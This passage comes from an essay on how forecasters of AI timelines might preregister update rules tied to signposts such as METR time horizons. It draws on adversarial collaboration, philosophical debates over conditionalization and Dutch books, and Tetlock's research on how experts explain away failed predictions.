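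The tension matters here because an update rule consists of likelihoods. A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows one way to resolve it. One person writes down the results of 100 coin tosses before any of them happen, and the first 99 come out as written. Another watches 99 tosses, writes down the results, and guesses that the next will be heads. Both assert the same sequence on the same evidence, but most people would trust the first person far more about the final toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the correct predictions show that this person almost certainly has some method. Philosophers call the view that prediction matters only as a sign of something else weak predictivism, and even many opponents of the stronger view accept it.

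Preregistration is useful for timeline forecasts because readers can't inspect the reasoning behind a forecaster's likelihoods and have to judge the forecaster instead. Suppose a reader thinks that one forecaster in ten can always tell whether a signpost will be reached, and that the rest guess at even odds. If a forecaster calls five unrelated signposts correctly in advance, the odds that she has the ability rise from 1/9 to 32/9, a probability of 78%. Someone who explains the same five results afterwards stays at 10%, since a guesser could have done that. If the five signposts all measure one trend, calling them correctly is little more evidence than calling one, which would raise the probability only to 18%.

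Several philosophers have explained why a theory is weaker when it is devised after the results are known. Peter Lipton argued that scientists who already know the result may bend a theory to fit it without noticing. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober compared this to overfitting, in which a curve follows the random errors in the data so closely that it predicts new data badly. Marc Lange added an exception. If the first 99 tosses of a coin alternate between heads and tails, someone who watched them is about as trustworthy on the next toss as someone who predicted them. Likewise, a forecaster gains little credit for predicting the next point on a smooth line that everyone can see.

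The Stanford Encyclopedia also quotes a philosopher, Dellsén, on the other side of the argument, who thinks people are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data that a theory was built to explain than data the theory predicted. A forecaster who has publicly predicted that a signpost will be reached wants it to be reached, which is a good reason to have someone else decide whether it was.

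### When opponents agree on the test

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk borrowed the idea of adversarial collaboration from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman had promoted it as an alternative to hostile exchanges of papers. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traced the idea to a disagreement about attention with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The result would come out as he predicted, and within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a scientist's IQ, and said that he also explained away the results when her experiments went against him.

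He thought this happened in good faith. Before the result is in, a theorist reasons forwards from her theory and can't see how it could produce the opponent's result without some extra assumption that is hard to find. The lazy solution is to concede provisionally that it couldn't. Once the result is in, she can reason backwards from it, and the assumption becomes much easier to find. Similarly, a forecaster who says that a missed signpost would lower her estimate may mean it, having not yet looked for reasons to discount the miss.

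Kahneman planned for these excuses in the rules he wrote with the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers. The rules require both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose another experiment after seeing the results. Even so, he expected few people to change their minds. When failed replications discredited some studies he had relied on in a chapter of a bestselling book, he retracted the chapter but found that his view of how the mind works hadn't changed at all.

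*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared two leading theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, an experience becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the way the parts of a network affect one another, and it is located mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories and a neutral team registered the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. Neutral laboratories then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for up to 1.5 seconds.

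The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The researchers didn't find the second burst, although the same method detected responses to the disappearance elsewhere in the brain. The integrated information theorists had predicted sustained synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Their theory did pass the registered test of how long the activity lasted. The neutral team gave no verdict, invited readers to weigh the evidence, and called for a formal way of combining results that differ in importance and reliability.

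Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, explains in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science* that the opponents agree beforehand to be willing to change their minds. Kahneman had predicted that they would go back on this. The evidence since then is mixed. Workspace theorists published their own reading of the data, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues set out a follow-up in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They write that a burst when the image vanishes "is not a direct prediction" of workspace theory, because it should occur only if the viewer notices the disappearance. The 2025 criteria had counted the missing burst against the theory, and this refinement, which may be reasonable, became prominent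 after the burst failed to appear.

The new protocol is better in one respect. For each test, Gibbons and colleagues fix the strength of evidence that will count, a likelihood ratio of 10 either way, and list the combination of outcomes each theory needs to pass. They also mark the disputed burst as a weak commitment. But the protocol still doesn't specify how far a pass or a failure should change anyone's confidence in a theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, by another group testing theories of consciousness, notes that in a joint experiment one theory may support a confident prediction while its rivals support only low-confidence ones, because they need extra assumptions to make any prediction. An update rule can express this difference directly. A forecaster who is barely committed to a signpost gives it 55% and one who is sure gives it 95%, so a miss counts much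 less against the first forecaster's view.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their mind. About a third described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Yet 27 of the 29 would take part in another, and most rated the resulting work above their other papers. The sample contains no one who abandoned a collaboration, and the scholars were reporting on themselves, so the true rate of change could well be lower. The participants' advice included writing down "conditional beliefs", meaning what each side would think after each result.

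Researchers do sometimes change their views in response to evidence. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe a dispute about people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. The researchers used language models to sort out the rival claims and draft experiments, which they then refined and preregistered. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses. The question was much narrower than the nature of consciousness, and probably less important to the researchers' careers.

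### What carries over to timelines

Forecasters can fairly easily copy the dated record, the visible old versions and the neutral judge. The Edinburgh registry suggests that they should also copy the reviewer. An opponent who reads an entry before its author registers it will notice loose wording that the author wouldn't. Habryka noticed such wording in the early stages of Kokotajlo's scenario, but only after Kokotajlo had posted it.

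Other parts don't transfer so easily, because a forecaster doesn't run the experiment. She can't stop collecting data at a convenient moment or discard awkward results, which removes many of the temptations that registration was designed to counter. But she also can't make the test more sensitive or repeat it with a larger sample. Her main temptation is to cite only the evidence that suits her forecast. AI has dozens of benchmarks, and someone who follows twenty of them will usually find one that did what her timeline implied. She should register all the signposts she intends to rely on, and treat anything else as a reason to write a new entry. She has also seen part of the data already, since METR publishes results one model at a time, so the entry should record the latest figure she had seen.

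A scientist's 5% error rate describes what would happen over many repetitions, but AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a probability of AGI by 2039 this way. Readers can check the forecaster's probabilities for signposts by seeing whether those she rates at 25% come true about a quarter of the time, but they will need many such forecasts before the comparison is informative.

The greatest difference between a preregistered trial and a registered forecast is where the likelihood ratio comes from. In a well-run trial, random assignment makes it possible to calculate how often a useless drug will appear to work. No procedure generates worlds in which AGI arrives in 2035, so the probability of a signpost in such a world is a matter of judgment. Two people can register ratios of 3 and 1 for the same signpost, follow every rule, and disagree as much after the result as they did before.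 Registration records their judgments before the result can influence them, but it doesn't ensure that those judgments are good.

### A specimen entry

The forecaster from the first worked example could turn her rule into an entry like this one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do will exist by 31 December 2039 |
| Lodged | 5 December 2026, with METR's latest published figure attached |
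| Prior | 20% |
| Signpost | METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least 160 hours for any AI model, or states that a model's horizon is above that |
| Deadline | Publication by 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | METR for the figure; for disputes about wording, a named referee who has no bet on the result |
| Reviewer | A forecaster with a much shorter or longer timeline, who comments before the entry is lodged |

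The earlier version of her rule treated everything except success as failure. This version adds a third outcome, in case METR stops publishing comparable figures.

| Outcome | Likelihood if AGI by 2039 | Likelihood if not | Chance of outcome | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 54% | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| Not reached | 36% | 72% | 65% | 11% |
| No verdict | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

She thinks METR is equally likely to stop publishing whether AGI is near or far, so her forecast would stay at 20% if it stopped. If she thought METR might stop because models had become too capable to test, she would need a higher figure in the left-hand column, and her forecast would then rise if METR stopped publishing.

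Lakens's five occasions give her a list of permitted grounds for departure, with a response to each.

| Ground | Example | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | METR replaces its set of test tasks | Uses the version METR treats as current on the deadline |
| Error in the entry | A slip in the arithmetic | Corrects it and leaves the old figure visible |
| Missing information | METR gives only a range that includes 160 hours | Accepts the referee's ruling |
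| Failed assumption | The model had seen the test tasks in training | Counts the result as no verdict |
| False supporting hypothesis | Models with long horizons turn out to fail most long projects in ordinary companies | Halves her trust in the measure, which gives 29% if reached and 15% if not |

The last row uses the earlier formula for partial trust in METR's graph, with r at 50%. It is the easiest row to abuse, because a critic of any benchmark can find some project on which a model failed. The forecaster should therefore name in the entry the study or survey that would count, or remove the row if she can't name one. Arguments she already knew on 5 December 2026 don't justify a departure, since she could have allowed for them in the likelihoods.

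Following Kahneman's rules, the entry also lets her use hindsight to add one more signpost within 60 days of the result. If she departs from the rule, she publishes the figure it gives next to her own, with her reason for departing from it.

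## Whether a forecaster is bound by an announced rule

The specimen entry lets its author depart from her own rule if she gives a reason. She could instead have promised to adopt whatever figure the rule produced, or made no commitment and judged the evidence afresh when it arrived. Philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1970s, usually in terms of conditionalization, which means setting the new probability of a claim equal to its old probability given the evidence.

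The question combines three claims that a person can accept or reject separately: that a forecaster should plan now to conditionalize on future evidence, that she must follow the plan when the evidence arrives, and that she owes the public an explanation if she announced the plan and then departs from it. Philosophers have good arguments for the first claim and weaker ones for the second. Whether she owes the public an explanation depends mostly on why people announce rules.

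### A plan that loses money either way

The philosopher David Lewis devised the best-known argument for planning to conditionalize, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It relies on a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a third forecaster gives her signpost a 40% chance and says that AGI by the end of 2039 is 50% likely if the signpost occurs. If it does occur, though, she will move her AGI forecast only to 30%. A bookmaker knows this, and she will trade at any price her probabilities make fair.

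The bookmaker sells her two tickets today. The AGI ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2039, with a full refund if the signpost doesn't occur. The signpost ticket costs 8 cents and pays 20 cents if the signpost occurs, which is fair because 40% of 20 cents is 8 cents. If the signpost occurs, the bookmaker offers 30 cents for the AGI ticket, and she sells because she now thinks it is worth 30 cents.

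| | Signpost occurs | Signpost doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| Buys AGI ticket | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Sells it back, or gets the refund | +$0.30 | +$0.50 |
| Buys signpost ticket | −$0.08 | −$0.08 |
| Collects on signpost ticket | +$0.20 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.08 | −$0.08 |

If she were going to overshoot to 70% instead, the bookmaker would start by buying the AGI ticket from her, and she would again lose 8 cents either way. But a forecaster who does move to 50% gets 50 cents for the ticket, so she gains 12 cents if the signpost occurs and loses 8 if it doesn't. This is a fair bet if the signpost has a 40% chance of occurring.

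The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if he foresees that the forecaster will depart from her rule. A forecaster who might as easily have gone to 70% as to 30% would have gained 32 cents on the same tickets by going to 70%. The argument therefore counts against a forecaster who plans to depart from her rule, or who departs so regularly that others can predict it, but not against one who changes her mind for a reason nobody could have foreseen.

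She could also see the trap and refuse the bets, but she would then be turning down prices that are fair by her own probabilities. Defenders of the argument say the real fault is this conflict within her opinions, and the money is only a way of showing it.

Few forecasters will meet such a bookmaker, but many will have to make decisions after the signpost. Suppose ours advises a foundation on a safety programme that costs $4 million and does $10 million worth of good if AGI arrives by 2039, and none otherwise. At 50%, the programme is worth $1 million more than it costs, so today she thinks the foundation should fund it if the signpost occurs. If she instead departs from her rule and moves to 30%, it will seem worth $1 million less than it costs, and she will advise against it. By her current probabilities, planning to depart has a 40% chance of losing $1 million, an expected cost of $400,000.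 Peter M. Brown proved the general result in 1976. Planning to conditionalize maximizes the expected value of one's later choices, and any other plan has a lower expected value for some set of choices.

The betting theorem also assumes that the forecaster will learn exactly one thing from a fixed list of possibilities. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), argues that some situations violate such assumptions and that the betting arguments are therefore invalid. News about AI seldom comes from a fixed list, and most good reasons for departing from a rule arise because the forecaster learns something that wasn't on the list.

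### Trusting one's future self

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used the same kind of bets to defend a principle called Reflection. Suppose a forecaster were to learn that next year she will put the probability of AGI by 2039 at r. On that supposition, she should put it at r now:

P(A | my later probability of A is r) = r.

Forecasters break this principle when they expect the next major model release to shorten their timelines, as earlier ones did, but don't shorten them today.

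Without restrictions, however, the principle leads to absurd results. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it should expect to have that confidence soon, but shouldn't expect to fly. A forecaster about to join an AI company may expect a year among enthusiastic colleagues to raise her forecast from 20% to 60%. She should raise it some of the way now if she expects the company to show her good evidence, but not if she expects only to pick up her colleagues' enthusiasm.

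Christensen also used these cases against the argument for conditionalization. If the betting argument seems to lead to a false conclusion about Reflection, it may not support conditionalization either. A bookmaker can profit from disagreement between two people as easily as from a change in one person's opinions. In 2023 a bookmaker could have sold Kokotajlo a $1 ticket on AGI by 2027 for 50 cents, bought an identical ticket from Erdil for 6 cents, and kept 44 cents whatever happened. Nobody would call either man irrational because of this, so defenders of the argument have to explain why disagreement between one person's earlier and later opinions is different.

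Critics of Reflection mostly use examples that resemble the story of Ulysses, as van Fraassen (1995) observed, because the person foresees a period in which their judgement will fail. Several philosophers have since limited Reflection to exclude such periods. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) applies it to favourable changes such as learning and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting.

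Others have tried to separate the two betting arguments. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Michael Rescorla argues that the case for Reflection depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, someone who violates Reflection but conditionalizes faces no sure loss, whereas someone who follows any other updating rule still does. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani argues that bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved. Mahtani concludes that the argument for Reflection fails this test, but leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization passes it.

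Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to impair his judgement. A forecaster who expects an impressive demonstration to sway her too much, or pride to stop her from changing her forecast, has the same reason to write a rule and follow it even when she later wants to abandon it. But this reason applies only when she has grounds to think her earlier judgement was better, and not if she expects to be wiser in 2027.

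### Plans judged by accuracy

A forecaster who cares about the truth and never bets may wonder why money should determine what she believes. An alternative is to score her probabilities by their distance from the truth, for instance with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better.

Our third forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely if the signpost occurs. If she plans to move to 50% in that case, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25. If she plans to move to 30%, she expects 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.29. She therefore expects to be less accurate if she plans to move to 30%. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace 2006) proves that, under certain conditions on the measure of accuracy, conditionalizing is the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy. The main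 condition is that any coherent set of probabilities must have a better expected score, calculated from those same probabilities, than every rival set. The Brier score meets this condition.

These expectations use the probabilities she has today. That makes sense while she is planning, but once the signpost has occurred she has information that her old probabilities didn't take into account, and it isn't obvious that she must still use them. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, therefore looked for an argument that doesn't rely on anyone's starting probabilities. They scored the prior and the plan together and asked whether another pair would be more accurate whatever happened.

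Such a pair exists for our forecaster. She gives the signpost a probability of 40%, the signpost followed by AGI 20%, and AGI 30% once the signpost has occurred. A rival gives 42%, 14.7% and 35%, which are coherent because 42% × 35% = 14.7%. The table shows the total Brier penalty for each of them. It leaves out the third probability if the signpost doesn't occur, because nobody then adopts it.

| What happens | Our forecaster | Rival |
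|---|---|---|
| No signpost | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| Signpost, then AGI by 2039 | 1.490 | 1.487 |
| Signpost, no AGI by 2039 | 0.490 | 0.481 |

The rival does slightly better in every row. Pettigrew and Briggs argued that any combination of a prior and a plan that violates conditionalization has a rival like this one, and that no combination that follows it does. A counterexample later showed that one claim in their theorem was false. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* cites both their work and further work by Nielsen for the results about planning.

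The rival in the table moves to 35%, not to the 50% that conditionalizing on our forecaster's own prior would require. So the comparison establishes that her three numbers are inconsistent, not that she should move to 50%. She could make them consistent by changing her forecast today. If she thinks 30% is the right response to the signpost, she should announce a rule that moves her to 30%.

Pettigrew and Briggs think that a forecaster's probabilities should fit together over time, but not that an earlier figure always obliges her to adopt a particular later one. They give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. The buyer would certainly have had more money by doing neither, but they only changed their mind, which isn't irrational. If the forecaster's earlier figure was unreasonable, staying consistent with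 it would preserve the mistake.

They say that a plan creates an obligation to carry it out only given a further principle, which the philosopher Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence. Under this principle, abandoning a plan is irrational, at least if nothing has happened that the planner didn't allow for. That exception matters a great deal for AI timelines, because something unforeseen has usually happened by the time a signpost comes due.

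### Why yesterday's opinion might not count

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, goes further and denies that earlier opinions bind later ones at all, because what a person should believe depends only on their current state of mind. He compares a physicist who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day with a conference hall full of physicists who hold different interpretations. Hedden thinks the cases differ because the people in the hall have different evidence, whereas the fickle physicist has the same evidence all day and so should have the same opinion all day. On this account, the physicist's mistake is not that he is inconsistent with himself, though we are tempted to blame him for that.

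Hedden treats the bookmaker's trick as a prisoner's dilemma, where two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if both had held back. The earlier self wants to buy the AGI ticket whatever the later self does, and the later self wants to sell it whatever the earlier self did. Together they lose money because they disagree, as two forecasters with different views, such as Kokotajlo and Erdil, would.

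This is less permissive for update rules than it sounds. Hedden favours the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational opinion. Someone who always held that opinion would conditionalize automatically, as long as they only gained evidence and never lost any. If 50% was the right forecast given the signpost, and the forecaster has learned only that the signpost occurred, then 50% is still right today. Going to 30% would mean that either the rule or the departure from it was a mistake. For those who think the evidence can leave several opinions open, Hedden mentions an alternative on which forecasters may change their minds but may not have a standing policy of abandoning their current probabilities. This again puts a stronger constraint on making plans than on carrying them out.

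Jennifer Carr defends the opposing view in *Don't Stop Believing*. If only the present matters, Carr argues, then a person can discard evidence without fault. For example, a man with strong views on capital punishment might read a study that contradicts them, forget it completely, and remain as confident as before. Under Hedden's theory, he is not at fault afterwards. Carr proposes that people should change their opinions only by updating on new evidence. The strong form of this rule would forbid a forecaster from correcting a bad figure after noticing an error, but Carr also describes a weaker form that applies only to opinions that were rational in the first place. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Abelard Podgorski argues that norms that apply over time can govern processes such as reasoning. A forecaster's reconsideration could then be faulty even if the resulting figure were defensible,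 for example if she reconsiders only when a result displeases her.

The two sides disagree most clearly about forgetting. Suppose that by the end of 2027 our forecaster can't remember why she thought the signpost unlikely if AGI was far off. Carr would have her rely on the evidence she once had, and Hedden on the evidence she has now. But if she published her reasons along with the rule, those reasons are part of her current evidence. Even on Hedden's view, she should then treat the rule as she would the opinion of a well-informed colleague, with the added advantage that she wrote it before she knew how things turned out.

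### Reasons that justify a departure

Everyone in this debate agrees that a forecaster should use all her evidence. Conditionalization applies when she learns the signpost and, in Gallow's phrase, "nothing stronger, and nothing else". That condition is hard to meet. The forecaster in the first worked example starts at 20% for AGI by 2039 and has promised to go to 43% if METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least 160 hours. But METR will publish a figure, which is stronger evidence than learning only that the threshold was met. Suppose she would have split her likelihoods as follows:

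| METR's figure | If AGI by 2039 | If not | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 to 320 hours | 35% | 16% | 35% |
| Above 320 hours | 25% | 4% | 61% |
| At least 160 hours (her announced signpost) | 60% | 20% | 43% |

If METR reports 170 hours and she goes to 35%, she has broken her rule as worded but followed the probabilities behind it. The same applies to other news. Suppose a survey that month finds that companies using the new model are still hiring as many engineers as before. If she thinks that, given the long time horizon, this finding is 30% likely if AGI is coming by 2039 and 60% likely if it isn't, her forecast should fall from 43% to 27%. If the survey had found the opposite, her forecast should have risen to 57%.

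How the forecaster learns of a result can matter as much as the result itself. Suppose an AI company has ten tests for its new model. She thinks the model has a 60% chance of passing each one if AGI is coming by 2039 and a 20% chance if not, independently of the others. If she picks one test in advance and the model passes, her likelihood ratio is 3 and her forecast rises to 43%. Suppose instead that the company runs all ten tests and announces one of the passes, chosen at random. At least one pass is almost certain if AGI is coming by 2039, and has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if not. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.12, and her forecast should rise to 22%. If her rule assumed that she had picked the test, but the company picked which pass to announce, she should depart from the rule.

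The report may also be false. The standard arguments for conditionalization assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. Rescorla pointed this out and offered a betting argument without the assumption, and Pettigrew (2020) extended the accuracy argument in the same way. In practice, conditionalization still can't raise a probability from zero, so a forecaster who becomes certain that a model has reached 160 hours can't return to doubt when METR withdraws the figure. She can avoid this by using METR's publication of the figure as her signpost, as the specimen entry does. The publication will still have happened if METR retracts the figure, and the retraction will be new evidence.

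The hardest case is a hypothesis that nobody had considered. Suppose a model reaches 160 hours because its developer runs thousands of cheap copies that try every approach and keep whatever passes the tests. Such a system may be bad at any work whose results it can't check, so it could reach the signpost even if AGI is decades away. The forecaster can't simply apply Bayes' rule, because the new hypothesis had no prior. A natural fix is to give it some prior probability now, taken proportionally from the old hypotheses, and then apply the rule as usual. If she thinks brute force would reach the signpost 90% of the time without bringing AGI by 2039, her updated forecast depends heavily on how much prior probability she gives it.

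| Share given to the new hypothesis | Probability of AGI by 2039 after the signpost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 24% |

She is choosing the share after seeing the result, and nothing she wrote earlier constrains it. She could have limited the problem by reserving a share in advance for explanations she hadn't thought of and roughly estimating how likely the signpost would be under them. That estimate would be little better than a guess, but she would have made it before she knew which guess would favour her.

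Finally, the original likelihoods may rest on a mistake. Suppose she discovers she based them on METR's 50% time horizons, which are longer than the 80% horizons in her signpost. With the right data, she would have put the probability of success at 40% if AGI is coming by 2039 and 10% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 4, so her forecast after success should be 50%. The arguments for conditionalization apply to an ideal reasoner who never makes such mistakes, so they don't cover how to correct one. She can still tell a correction from a change of opinion by checking whether she would have been mistaken whatever METR reported. Here she would have been, and the correction also raises her forecast after failure from 11% to 14%.

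### When a reason is also an excuse

A critic can reply that anyone who doesn't want to revise a forecast can appeal to each of these grounds. There is always evidence beyond the named signpost, someone always chose which results to publish, and a clever person can quickly think of a new hypothesis. Experts whose forecasts fail give reasons much like these, and they may believe them as sincerely as Kahneman and his wife believed theirs.

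The danger the critic describes is real, but refusing all departures from the rule would be worse. If the model had seen METR's test tasks during training, a forecaster who moved to 43% anyway would be publishing a number she knew was wrong. The rule only summarized what she thought the evidence would mean, so following it when the evidence means something else would make her forecast less accurate.

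The betting argument is a better way to limit excuses, because it applies to predictable departures. Suppose our third forecaster has announced several rules that called for 50% after a signpost, and each time has found a reason to stop at 30%. Any one of her reasons may be good, but her readers can now predict that she will stop at 30% next time too. The bookmaker could predict it as well, and would again have a sure profit of 8 cents. She should either announce 30% next time or stop trusting the part of her judgement that keeps finding reasons to depart from her rules.

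A similar check works without bets. Before the signpost occurs, her announced 43% should equal the average of the figures she might reach after hearing everything else, weighted by their probabilities. In the survey example, she had a 47% chance of ending at 27% and a 53% chance of ending at 57%, which average to 43%. Honest departures should therefore sometimes take her further from her starting point than the rule would. If her departures always bring her back towards her starting point, she either writes poor rules or notices only one kind of evidence. Readers need a record of several departures to see such a pattern.

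To judge a single departure from her rule, a forecaster can ask whether she would have applied the same reason if the result had gone the other way. If she discounts a long time horizon because METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work, she should also have been ready to discount a short one. If she would have accepted a short one as proof that AGI is far off, her objection to the measure isn't why she is keeping her forecast unchanged. She can also ask whether an opponent would have accepted the reason before the result came in. An opponent would easily have accepted a leak of the test questions, but probably not a new theory of why long tasks don't matter.

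These considerations favour treating an announced rule as a default. The forecaster adopts the rule's figure unless she can give a specific reason not to, and she can move further from it the less that reason depends on judgements she made after seeing the result. A corrected calculation can replace the old figure entirely, but the brute-force hypothesis shouldn't, because she chose its probability with hindsight. If she thinks there is an even chance that she would have given it 10% beforehand, and otherwise nothing, about 37% is a reasonable compromise between the rule's 43% and the revised 32%.

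Someone who thinks that only present evidence matters can also accept the default, because it gives weight to a judgement formed without hindsight. The default also covers rules with gaps. In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), Justin Snedegar argues that rationality requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans over time. In 2023, none of the three forecasters gave a figure for a signpost that arrives late. If one does arrive late, a forecaster who left that gap shouldn't treat her rule as void. She should work out what her stated figures imply for the late result and adopt that.

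A forecaster who keeps her rule private can change her mind without telling anyone and wrong nobody. Van Fraassen held that people who report their own probabilities are making commitments, not merely describing themselves. *Reflections on reflection* (1994), by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, calls this view voluntarism. If that is right, departing from a public rule is a little like breaking a promise. The forecaster may have good reason to do it, but she owes an explanation to the people who relied on the rule.

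The duty doesn't depend on van Fraassen being right, however. Even if the rule only described how she would react, she invited readers to use it. A colleague may have taken her likelihoods as a starting point, or an official may have planned around her 43%. When she ends up at 27%, her description proves false, and they need to know whether she learned something else, found an error or didn't want to move. Each reason should affect their trust in her next rule differently. They may find her reason weak, as readers could when Erdil departed in 2026 from what he had said in 2023, but they can argue with it only if she states it.

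## How far experts have followed their own stated likelihoods

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to measuring whether people keep to their own update rules. He asked experts how probable an event was if their own view of the world was correct, and how probable it was if a rival view was correct. Once the outcome was known, he compared how much they changed their minds with how much Bayes' rule required. When their forecasts failed, one kind of expert made less than a fifth of the required change.

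The project grew out of arguments over the Soviet Union in the 1980s. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes how political advisers on the left and right explained away their wrong predictions about Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the collapse that followed. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which nobody gets any feedback from events.

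### The reputational bets

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers almost twenty years of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or strengthening it at the next election, and the expert split ten points among them.

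For what he called reputational bets, Tetlock also asked experts how confident they were in their own understanding of the forces at work. They then judged how likely the outcomes were, first assuming that this understanding was correct and then assuming that the most influential rival view was. Once the result was known, they rated their confidence again.

Suppose an expert is 70% confident that voters punish governments for hard times, while her rivals think voters rally round a leader in a crisis. She gives the government an 80% chance of losing ground if she is right and a 30% chance if they are. If the government loses ground, the odds on her view rise from 7/3 to 7/3 × 0.8/0.3 = 6.2, a probability of 86%. If it holds on, they fall to 7/3 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.67, or 40%.

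Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms for two styles of thinking. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Chapter 4 of *Expert Political Judgment* gives the average share of the required change that each group made after correct and wrong forecasts. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book reports all four figures, and Collins confirms the two for wrong forecasts. The table applies these figures to the expert in the example.

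| Her forecast was | Bayes' rule requires | Hedgehogs' share | A hedgehog ends at | Foxes' share | A fox ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% → 86% | 80% | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong | 70% → 40% | 19% | 64% | 59% | 52% |

In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

The difference between the shares of the required rise and fall that a group makes matters more than the size of either share. Before the election, the expert gives the government a 65% chance of losing ground (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%). Her required rise times 65% and her required fall times 35% both equal 10.5 points. A hedgehog who makes 80% of the rise and 19% of the fall can therefore expect to gain 10.5 × (0.80 − 0.19) = 6.4 points of confidence just by placing the bet. A fox can expect to gain 0.1, because foxes moved too little in both directions by about the same proportion.

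The result is worse for a hedgehog whose view is false. The government then has only a 30% chance of losing ground, and someone who followed Bayes' rule would lose 16 points of confidence on average, while a fox would lose about 10. The hedgehog would lose 0.1, because occasional lucky successes restore the confidence lost after failures. Such an expert could make predictions for a whole career without learning that the theory was wrong.

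Careless likelihoods could explain part of the shortfall, but not the whole pattern. Collins points out that the experts were filling in a survey, probably off the top of their heads, with nothing at stake. If the expert's 80% was careless, her later reluctance to fall to 40% might reflect a better estimate. But to justify falling only to 64%, she would have needed an original likelihood of about 46%, and a success should then have moved her only half as far as her stated likelihoods required. Hedgehogs moved 80% as far after a success. They seem to have doubted their estimates mainly when the result was unwelcome.

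The experts also made a mistake before any result came in. They almost always calculated their overall forecasts as if their own view were certainly right. The expert in the example should say that the government has a 65% chance of losing ground, but most of Tetlock's experts would have said 80%. A forecaster who does this for AI timelines gives the probability of a signpost assuming the future she thinks most likely, and ignores other possible futures. Her forecasts will be overconfident, and she will be surprised more often than she expects.

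### Seven ways of not being wrong

When their forecasts failed, experts gave reasons that Tetlock called belief-system defences. LeCompte lists seven. The table restates each as someone with a short AI timeline might use it, and adds what that person could have written in advance to make the defence legitimate.

| Defence | What she might say | What she could have written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
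| The test was unfair | "I assumed that investment would keep growing" | The condition, and a separate forecast in case it fails |
| An outside shock | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | The probability of such a shock |
| A close call | "The best model reached 150 hours, and I said 160" | A likelihood for results just under the threshold |
| Wrong timing | "It will happen next year" | A likelihood for late arrival |
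| Nobody can predict such things | "The field is chaotic" | Likelihoods close together, so that no result moves her far |
| The right mistake | "It was safer to warn people too early" | Her advice, kept separate from her probability |
| Bad luck | "I said 80%, and the other 20% happened" | Nothing, because 80% already allows for it |

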